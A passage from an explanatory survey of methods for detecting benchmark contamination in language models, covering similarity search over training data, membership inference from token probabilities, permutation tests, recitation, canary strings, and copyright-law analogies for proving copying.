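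TRACER sorts pairs into these categories in four stages:

1. Normalisation: a language model rewrites every task description in a short, uniform style.
2. Triage: the system computes how similar the embeddings of each test task and training task are. It labels pairs scoring at least 0.9 as functionally identical and pairs scoring at most 0.6 as unrelated.
3. Verification: a language model assigns each remaining pair to a category, after comparing the tasks' aims, inputs, outputs and logic.
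4. Screening: a language model judges whether either task is trivial. If so, TRACER does not report the pair as contamination.

The researchers tested the system on 540 pairs, 60 from each combination of three benchmarks (MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench) and three post-training datasets. Two of the researchers labelled every pair independently and then settled their disagreements.

To compare TRACER with older methods, they merged the first three categories into one, contaminated. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

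F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Program similarity, adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ROOTS, a word-matching search | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Both TRACER and the LLM Decontaminator used GPT-5, so TRACER's advantage does not come from a better language model. Part of it comes from the definition of contamination, because the LLM Decontaminator looks for rewordings and 128 of the 265 contaminated pairs only share logic. A method that detected every identical or nearly identical task and nothing else would have a recall of 137/265, or 52%. The LLM Decontaminator flagged about 45 pairs, all correctly, for a recall of about 17%.

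The test set also has a much higher share of contaminated pairs than a typical search would encounter. The researchers drew it from pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5, and 49% of the pairs were contaminated. TRACER wrongly flagged about 18 of the 275 unrelated pairs, or 6.6%. If only 5% of the pairs in another pool were contaminated, the same error rates would give a precision of about 42%, so most flagged pairs would be false alarms.

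Di and colleagues then removed one stage at a time and measured F1 on the original four categories:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.91 |
| Without normalisation | 0.72 |
| Without triage | 0.89 |
| Embedding similarity in place of verification | 0.37 |
| Without screening | 0.74 |

Triage mainly saves money. It cut the pairs that GPT-5 had to read from 171,654 to 13,489, and the estimated cost from $1,636 to $129. Verification matters most, because embeddings can find tasks on the same topic but are a poor guide to whether two tasks have the same solution. The choice of language model also matters, since F1 fell to 0.72 with the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

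About half of GPT-5's 59 errors occurred because it failed to recognise that two tasks shared the same logic. For example, it classified two prime-factorisation tasks as nearly identical because one asked for a program in PHP, but the researchers considered them functionally identical. In most of the other errors, it confused neighbouring categories.

### Trivial tasks in TRACER's labels

Screening raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.91, but the meaning of this gain depends on how the annotators labelled trivial tasks, which Di and colleagues do not explain. They report that annotators judged whether tasks were equivalent in purpose and solution strategy, and they mention no exception for trivial ones.

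The screening instructions define a trivial task as a single basic operation that usually corresponds to a built-in function, such as finding the largest element of an array. The researchers also use this task as their example of a functionally identical pair. An annotator who followed the example would label the pair identical, but the screening stage would discard it.

The results suggest that the annotators usually did not follow the example. Screening can only withdraw findings of contamination, and withdrawing a correct one lowers the score. It therefore improves agreement with the labels only if the annotators had marked most of the discarded pairs as unrelated. Alternatively, the researchers may have left discarded pairs out of the calculation.

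In either case, the gain does not show that excluding trivial tasks is right. If the annotators marked them as unrelated, the screening stage does well because it applies the annotators' rule. The other methods had no such stage, so any of them that correctly matched two identical trivial tasks would have lost precision.

The experiments show how well TRACER reproduces human judgements about pairs of tasks. They did not measure any model's benchmark score, so they do not show which of TRACER's categories inflate scores.

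### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues both searched for duplicates and trained models on them. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Unlike TRACER's categories, this definition is asymmetric. A training task that asks which elements two lists share is a duplicate of a test task that asks only whether they share any. The reverse does not hold, because knowing that two lists share an element does not tell you which one it is.

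The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. For every item in MBPP and CodeForces, they retrieved the most similar texts from each of five datasets and had a Gemini model judge up to 100 of them. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

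They found duplicates for every MBPP task and at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. They found none for MuSR's murder mysteries, and few for ZebraLogic apart from the exact copies mentioned earlier.

They call their figures lower bounds because the search was incomplete and the judge missed some duplicates. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.

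However, checking 100 candidates per item gives the judge many chances to report a false match. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, and its errors were independent, an item with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of appearing to have at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The second check reduces this risk by an unknown amount.

For about 90% of the MBPP tasks, the closest match was a duplicate, so the result does not depend on checking lower-ranked matches. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because this was true of only 28.4% of the problems.

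The definition also allows some loose matches. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The pipeline matched it with an exercise on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but only after one replaces each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. Someone who had practised the list exercise would still have to think of that step. This pair would probably count as shared logic under TRACER's categories.

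### How far the gains spread

Finding a duplicate does not show that it raised a score, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran the MuSR experiment described earlier on other benchmarks too, again training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items. On MuSR, the gains had spread to the other half but not to a related benchmark. MBPP, with HumanEval as the related benchmark, gave a different pattern:

| Training material | Accuracy on the duplicated half | Accuracy on the other half | Accuracy on HumanEval |
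|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies helped almost only on the copied items, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped less on those items but seem to have also helped on the other half and on HumanEval. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the seven-point rise on the other half could be partly chance. The rise of almost 12 points on HumanEval looks like ordinary learning, since a student who practises many short Python exercises should get better at others.

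The similar texts that were not duplicates brought no clear improvement, which suggests that sharing a topic is not enough. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of duplication, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers that accompanied the duplicates. When the researchers used the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher for MuSR, accuracy after training was about four points lower, so some of the improvement came from the quality of the teaching.

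On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and to 43.4% on the other. Training on semantic duplicates hardly helped, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy to about 28%. About half of ZebraLogic was in Olmo 3's post-training data, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

The model in these experiments trained almost entirely on duplicates, so the researchers also tried a more realistic mixture. About 40% of the MBPP candidates they had sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were duplicates, which implies about four duplicates of any given task per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004). They applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo 3's data apparently contained no natural duplicates of it. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with duplicates of 125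 MuSR items, four for each item.

After ten passes through this set, three models did better on the other 125 items than clean versions trained only on ordinary examples. The gain was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing, since its two versions were level after five passes and part of the later gap came from a drop in the clean version's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%.

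The mixture may also contain more duplicates than real data does, even if its rate for a single item is realistic. If each of the 257 MBPP tasks in the test set had four duplicates of its own per 10,000 examples, a tenth of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. More likely, many texts match several tasks at once, since MBPP has many similar list exercises. In the experiment, each duplicate belonged to only one MuSR item, and the duplicates together made up 5% of the data.

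Riddell and colleagues removed the leaked items and rescored the rest, but such spillovers may also have affected scores on the remaining items. If so, the fall from 41.6% to 33.8% reflects only part of the effect.

### Whether to discard trivial items that leaked

MBPP includes a task to find the smallest number in a list, with the solution `return min(xs)`. The Stack contains at least ten perfect matches for this solution. GPT-3's frequency rule would exclude a phrase this common if it were long enough, and TRACER's screening stage should discard the task as trivial. Whether these exclusions are right depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

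Finding that line in the training data is not evidence that MBPP leaked, because any large collection of Python code would contain it even if the benchmark had never existed. Counting such matches would make nearly every training set look contaminated.

Discarding the item usually makes little difference to an estimate of how much a leak inflated the score. A competent model would solve it anyway, so p_g is close to 1 and p_m − p_g is close to zero. It is also hard to imagine an equivalent unseen item, because every programmer and every code model has met this task, and solving something so basic is mostly a matter of remembering the answer.

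The argument is weaker for short items that depend on a particular fact. Spiesberger and colleagues found a C++ function for the volume of a sphere that duplicates an MBPP task. The program takes one line if you know the formula. A model may have learned this formula because it is so common, and still fail on a less familiar solid. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can turn a geometrical description into code, an equivalent unseen item would use the less familiar solid, so the leak could inflate the score.

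A task that looks trivial to a person may be difficult for the model under test. CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5% of the 104 MBPP tasks with perfect matches in the Stack, although several of those were one-line programs. For a weak model, p_g may be low even on such tasks, so a leak can greatly increase its chance of solving them. TRACER's screening stage uses only the task description, so it cannot account for the model's ability. A better test of triviality would be whether comparable models without the leak solve the item.

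Discarding trivial matches can also make a contamination report misleading. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 items leaked and 20 of those are trivial. A report that discards the trivial ones gives a contamination rate of 10%, but all 30 leaked items still count towards the score. If the evaluator reports the 20 trivial matches separately, readers can see how much the result depends on the filter.

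An item's wording can also be good evidence when its task is not. One MBPP description asks for a function to convert a string to a list, but it begins with garbled web links that someone evidently pasted in by mistake. Many tutorials contain the task, but a training document that also contains the links almost certainly came from MBPP. TRACER's normalisation stage would probably delete the links before comparing the tasks, so a search for leaks should examine the original wording first.

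## Reading contamination from a model's probabilities and recitations

Few evaluators can search a model's training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the developers of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed their training data. Without that data, an evaluator has to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour. The model may assign a suspiciously high probability to the wording of a test item or continue the item word for word.

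### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

A language model processes text as tokens, which in ordinary prose are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text. This product is tiny for any long text, so researchers add up logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood:

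log p(x) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

Perplexity turns the average over the text's N tokens into a more intuitive number:

perplexity(x) = exp(−log p(x) / N)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so an unusually low perplexity suggests the model may have been trained on that text. Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether it was.

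Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a variant called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least probable tokens. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text will usually contain a few words the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data is less likely to. The score is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, where E is the number of those tokens:

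Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

Shi and colleagues tried five values of k and settled on 20. In a text of five tokens, the score then depends on a single token. Here are two such texts with invented probabilities:

| | Token probabilities | Perplexity | Min-20% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | 4.4 | log 0.01 = −4.6 |
| Text B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.4 | log 0.2 = −1.6 |

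Perplexity cannot distinguish the two texts. Min-K% Prob ranks text B as more likely to come from the training data, because text A contains a word to which the model assigned a very low probability.

To test Min-K% Prob, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. It has 394 older articles, which the tested models had probably been trained on, and 394 written after the start of 2023, too late to be in the training data. The method reached an average AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

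### Why ordinary wording looks familiar

A text can be predictable even if the model was never trained on it. Almost any model will assign a high probability to the last word of "What is the capital of France?", whether or not a benchmark with that question leaked. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as training data if it consists of common words. Conventional phrasing is the equivalent of scènes à faire, because it makes a text look familiar for reasons unrelated to copying.

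One remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood that a reference model, trained on similar data without the item, assigns to the same text:

calibrated score = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

Suppose the target model gives one question a log-likelihood of −30 and the reference model gives it −32, while a second question gets −60 and −80. Subtracting the reference model's value from the target model's gives calibrated scores of 2 and 20, so the second question is more suspicious. The first has the higher log-likelihood under the target model only because it is easy to predict. Subtraction acts as a filter because it removes the part of the probability that any similar model would assign. The result is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, in which the reference model's probability estimates how probable the text would be without a leak.

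*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) describes several substitutes for a reference model that need less compute. Zlib, named after a compression program, divides the text's loss (its negative log-likelihood) by its compressed size, so that repetitive text does not look suspicious merely because it is simple. Another method adjusts for how common each token is in a separate collection of text. Min-K%++ compares each token's probability with the mean and spread of the model's predictions at that position.

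A reference model is useful only if it has not been trained on the test items. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found it hard to choose one because developers collect much of the same web text. If both models were trained on the benchmark, subtracting the reference model's score removes the evidence of the leak. MOSS's frequency filter has the same problem. It ignores code that appears in many submissions, so it misses the copying when half a class copies from one group chat.

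The evaluator can also compare the suspected items with texts of the same kind that the model was not trained on, which serve as an independent baseline. But if those texts differ in some other way, such as their subject or date, the comparison may reflect that difference instead of contamination.

### Tests of membership inference

Duan and colleagues tested five methods for telling training texts from unseen ones, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob, on models trained on the Pile. They took the unseen texts from a part of the Pile that its creators had held out. No method reached an AUROC of 0.6 except on GitHub code, where the best result was about 0.72.

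They suggested two reasons. The models were trained on most of their very large datasets only about once, so individual texts left little trace. Unseen texts also shared many passages with the training data. In an average unseen Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also appeared in the training set. When the researchers kept only unseen articles with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUROC of the perplexity method rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on the largest model. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GitHub code had the highest overlap and was the easiest to classify.

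Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, several years after the training data. On the largest model, Min-K% Prob's score rose from 0.517 to 0.719, and the reference-model method's from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles mention new people and events, so a method can recognise them without detecting whether the model was trained on the older ones. WikiMIA also separates its articles by date. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates fully explained those experiments' better results. But one of Shi and colleagues' findings also suggests that dates contributed. Min-K% Prob still averaged about 0.71 after ChatGPT reworded the articles, and one would expect a larger drop if the method had been detecting memorised wording.

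Results on older open models have remained modest. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 for Min-K% Prob on original text, depending on the text's length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind detection methods. They tested the assumptions that a model assigns higher probabilities to texts it was trained on, that it ranks the next words in those texts near the top of its predictions, and that its predictions for them vary less. On data from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the methods performed close to chance. Results varied greatly on data from fine-tuning, a shorter later stage. Perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.994 on one medical dataset, while the average across methods on another was 0.52. When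 the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, the result depended mostly on which area was easier to predict. From their tests and earlier research, Fu and colleagues concluded that six of the eight assumptions can fail.

Better reference models help only to a point. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a powerful method that requires training many reference models. They trained theirs on more than 20 billion tokens and tested targets with up to a billion parameters. The method beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Many decisions about individual texts were so sensitive to randomness in training that they were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. An evaluator therefore cannot use such a method to list the leaked items and calculate f in the mixture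 formula.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often teach them to do this by fine-tuning on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately leaked half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks into the fine-tuning stage. They then tested whether ten detection methods could tell the leaked questions from the rest.

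Several methods could detect the leak at first. They did much worse after a fairly short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, and kept getting worse as this training continued. The models' scores were still inflated, so the training had not removed the effect of the leak. In another experiment, the researchers leaked questions with worked solutions to models that could already reason well. Scores generally rose, sometimes by a lot, but most detection methods did little better than guessing.

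In that second experiment, the models also became more confident on similar questions that had not leaked. A detector that compares the two halves will miss such a change, just as comparing the two halves of MuSR would have missed the inflation there. If these methods find nothing in a reasoning model, that is only weak evidence that its score is not inflated.

### Pooling evidence across a benchmark

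An evaluator may not need to know which items leaked. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference still works on language models if it combines evidence from many documents. To see roughly why, suppose training on an item raises its familiarity score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.56, which is nearly useless for a single item. But the average scores of 1,000 leaked items and 1,000 comparable unseen ones would differ by about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would explain.

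Pooling reduces random error but does not remove a systematic difference between the two groups. If the unseen items are newer or harder to predict, a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

#### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method that needs no separate set of unseen items. CoDeC measures how a model's confidence in one item changes when another item from the same dataset comes before it in the prompt. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the format, vocabulary and subject. If the model was trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little information and may disrupt a memorised sequence.

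For each item x, the evaluator calculates the change in average log-probability per token:

Δ(x) = log p(x with another item before it) − log p(x alone)

The dataset's score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the extra item lowers the model's confidence in 870 of 1,000 items, the score is 87%. About 100 items are enough for a stable estimate.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. They measured how well each method separated whole datasets that the models had been trained on from datasets published later:

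| Method | AUROC for whole datasets |
|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.999 |
| Zlib | 0.896 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.785 |
| Average log-probability | 0.757 |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier results for single texts. The groups also differed in more than exposure. The training datasets were mostly large general collections such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. In a second experiment that addressed this problem, the researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, including some the models had not seen before, and the scores rose above 90% every time.

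The same experiment showed that CoDeC does not detect individual test items. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had not been trained on. A developer who trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions, which Palavalli and colleagues would consider legitimate, might therefore get the same result as one who trained on the test itself. Zawalski and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model relies on patterns specific to the dataset, and accept that it does not prove the dataset was in the training data.

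The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination. Very diverse datasets can reach 60% without a leak, because one item contains little information about the next. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, including one known to be uncontaminated. A model that predates the benchmark provides an independent baseline for the dataset's normal score.

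CoDeC needs a model that still predicts ordinary text well. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning had made it tend to end the text and start a dialogue or a chain of thought, so adding context lowered its confidence even when the context was an exact copy of the item. Wang and colleagues did not include CoDeC among the ten methods they tested, so their experiments do not show whether it can detect a leak after reinforcement learning.

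### A test based on the order of items

Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. If 1,000 unrelated questions were shuffled before publication, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this to build a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms.

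The basic version works as follows:

1. Join the items in their published order and calculate the log-likelihood of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items m times and calculate the log-likelihood of each shuffled sequence.
3. Count the shuffled sequences with a higher log-likelihood than the published one.

The p-value is then:

p = (number of shuffled sequences that score higher + 1) / (m + 1)

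If none of 99 shuffled sequences scores higher, p = 1/100, or 0.01. A model that had no exposure to the file would produce a result this extreme once in 100 tests. The probability of contamination also depends on how likely a leak was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that contamination is 99% likely.

Getting a very small p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into consecutive groups of items. For each group, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero. This can give a tiny p-value with about 50 shuffles per group, although the guarantee on false alarms becomes approximate.

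To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 items, and varied the number of copies of each from 1 to 100. The method gave p-values close to zero for test sets with at least ten copies, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When the researchers applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

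The item order makes good evidence because nothing about the task dictates it, just as nothing would lead an independent programmer to choose the odd variable name in the list-flattening example. The test needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it can work only if the training data kept many items in their published order. It would miss leaks through separate blog posts, shuffled copies or reworded items. A positive result also does not show that the benchmark score rose.

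The p-value is valid only if every order was equally likely beforehand. Fu and colleagues doubt that this holds for coding and reasoning benchmarks. An author might put easy problems first or group them by topic, and a model could assign such an order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it examined except the base version of Gemma. One flagged benchmark, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, the published order is easier to predict than a shuffled one, and the result may be a false alarm.

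### Recitation

An evaluator can also give a model the beginning of an item and see whether it produces the rest. This test requires only the model's answers. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, 2024) tried it with Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs and their fixes. They gave codegen-multi, an older code model, the first lines of a function from one corrected file. The model continued the function verbatim, including one comment about assuming three matches and another about an upper limit of 20%. A programmer working independently could have chosen other numbers or left out the comments.

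*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that such a recitation is evidence that the model's weights encode the text in some form. The weights do not store it like a file in a folder. Generation often involves chance, so if a model recites a passage in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts will all miss it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A failure to recite is therefore weak evidence that the model did not memorise the text.

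Short matches are much less informative than the long Defects4J recitation. Ramos and colleagues measured how often models correctly predicted the next five tokens at various points in a file. On recent code that the models had probably not been trained on, the average across models was 47% for Java and 48% for Python, which the researchers attribute to common coding patterns. This recent code serves as an independent baseline. Codegen-multi was correct 82% of the time on Defects4J, and the evidence of memorisation is the difference of roughly 34 percentage points.

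Even a perfect recitation may not show that the benchmark's own files leaked. The bugs in Defects4J come from popular open-source projects, so the model could have learned the corrected code from those projects. This common source would matter to a court deciding who copied from whom, but it matters less to an evaluator because the model has memorised the solution either way.

#### Striking similarity

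Under US copyright case law, a plaintiff who cannot prove access may rely on striking similarity, which means that the works are so alike that independent creation is implausible. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a dispute over Cole Porter's songs, the Second Circuit said that without evidence of access, the similarities must be strong enough to rule out independent creation.

Courts do not always accept this as a complete substitute for evidence of access. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a songwriter accused the Bee Gees of copying his tune for "How Deep Is Your Love". His expert testified that nobody could have written the two songs independently. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, still rejected the claim because the songwriter had not shown a reasonable possibility that the band had heard his song. One reason for caution is that two works may be similar because both drew on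 the same earlier source.

*LiCoEval* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned striking similarity into a threshold for generated code. It used an empirical study to set how similar a model's output must be to open-source code to exclude independent creation, and counted output that met this standard as copied. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the code from the leading models met the standard. The benchmark then tests whether a model gives the correct licence for such code, which most of the 14 models often failed to do.

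Such a threshold must depend on more than similarity, because short code can match without copying, as Thompson and Ritchie's identical programs show. The code must also be long or unusual enough that the programmer had real choices in writing it.

*CodeIPPrompt* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds prompts from licensed programs, lets a model complete them, and uses the classroom plagiarism detectors JPlag and Dolos to measure how similar the results are to licensed code. Every model tested produced code that the researchers considered to violate licences.

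The scores have the same limits as in the classroom. The prompt is another source of similarity, because it comes from the licensed program and constrains what can sensibly follow. To isolate memorisation, an evaluator would need to give the same prompts to comparable models trained without that program and use their similarity scores as a baseline.

### SWE-bench Verified

Recitation contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks. It has 500 tasks based on problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and recommended against using it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the company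 wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks, so these models had been trained on at least some of this material. The recitations do not show how many tasks leaked or how many points the leak added to the models' scores.

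OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%), chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 tasks are still more than 16% of the total. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed.

Faulty tests can make memorisation more valuable. If a test calls a function by a name that the task description never mentions, a model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail, while one that recalls the original fix will pass. In the mixture formula, p_g is close to zero for such a task even if the model programs very well, so a leak can add almost a full point per task. Models often failed the audited tasks, which suggests that they did not reliably recall most of those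 fixes. But passing a test that depends on an unstated detail is evidence of recall.

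## Planted marks and shared errors

If a model produces a function name that a test requires but the task never mentions, this can be evidence that the model is recalling the solution, because nothing in the task leads to that name. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) note in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* that publishers have used the same principle to detect copying. Mapmakers added fictitious streets, and dictionary publishers added fabricated entries.

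In the likelihood ratio, P(match | created independently) is close to zero for a made-up street on a map but high for a standard sorting routine, because independent programmers have good reason to use one.

### Fictitious listings and shared bugs

Rural Telephone Service published a directory with about 7,700 listings for its part of Kansas. When Rural refused to license the listings to Feist Publications for a larger directory, Feist used them anyway. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious listings that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

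The other 1,305 matches are weaker evidence, because anyone who surveyed the area would have recorded the same names and numbers. Nobody could have found the four fictitious subscribers that way, so Feist must have drawn on Rural's directory, which is probably the source of the other matches too. Rural still lost, because the Court held that anyone may copy facts.

According to the *Harbor Software* brief, which Digital Law Online quotes, the developer noticed his own program's misbehaviour in a competing program that former employees of his company had written. The case grew to include claims of extensive code theft. However, a shared bug has more innocent explanations, such as a common author or a shared library, than a fictitious listing does. A mark chosen at random is stronger evidence, because no habit or common difficulty would lead anyone else to choose it.

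### Canary strings and the rank test

A canary string is a unique random string that benchmark authors place in their files. Before training a model, developers can discard any document that contains it. If they don't, outsiders may later find that the model can reproduce the string. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that developers who filtered only for BIG-bench would exclude them too.

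Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, set out a test for such marks. The author draws one string at random from m + 1 candidates, publishes it and keeps the other m private. An evaluator later ranks all the candidates by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model had no exposure to the published string, that string is no more likely than any other to come first. When it does come first, the p-value is therefore:

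p = 1/(m + 1)

With m private strings, the probability of a place among the top k is at most k/(m + 1). If there are 999 private strings, first place gives p = 0.001 and fifth place gives p = 0.005.

A model may find some strings easier to predict than others, but this does not bias the test, because each string was equally likely to be published. An ordinary exam question has no such equally likely alternatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that membership inference on ordinary text cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on it, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the text to see how it would have behaved. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the same principle, comparing an inserted random mark with other random marks.

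If a model outputs a long string in full, no ranking is necessary. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a correct guess is practically impossible.

The test also assumes that the mark did not spread to other documents after it was published. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem by supposing that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on encyclopedia articles and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an unused name such as "Leo Osborne". A canary string avoids this problem only if people do not quote it elsewhere.

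### Models that can recite the BIG-bench string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce the BIG-bench string. Unless a model looked the string up during the test, it must have learned it from training data. But reproducing the string does not show which document it came from, or whether that document contained any test items, because people have also quoted the string elsewhere, for instance in blog posts about evaluation.

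The post cites Dave Orr's confirmation that Google does not filter by canary string. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google removes text containing benchmark questions, with or without the string, and argues that this is the stronger filter. The post's author disagrees, because Google may not think of every benchmark, and a discussion can reveal an answer without quoting the question. Using both filters would address both concerns. Google's method could remove every BIG-bench question and still leave a blog post that quotes the string. Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters by canary string, which makes the result for Claude Opus 4.5 harder to explain.

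A model trained on benchmark files may memorise their canary string without memorising the test items, because the string appears in many files while an item may appear in only one. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks on GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training. The model perfectly recalled large portions of code for four of the tasks. This is evidence that some files leaked, but it does not show that the model had learned the answers to all 19 tasks.

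Reciting the test items is more direct evidence. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined base models of this kind on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of the models changed. This correction is severe because it assumes that a model could not have solved any recited item unaided. It subtracts f·p_m in the mixture formula, whereas the inflation is only f·(p_m − p_g).

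A model's failure to produce a canary string is weak evidence that a benchmark did not leak. A developer may discard every file containing the string but keep a forum post that repeats the questions without it. Many benchmarks also have no canary string. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists MMLU, MATH, ARC and HellaSwag among them.
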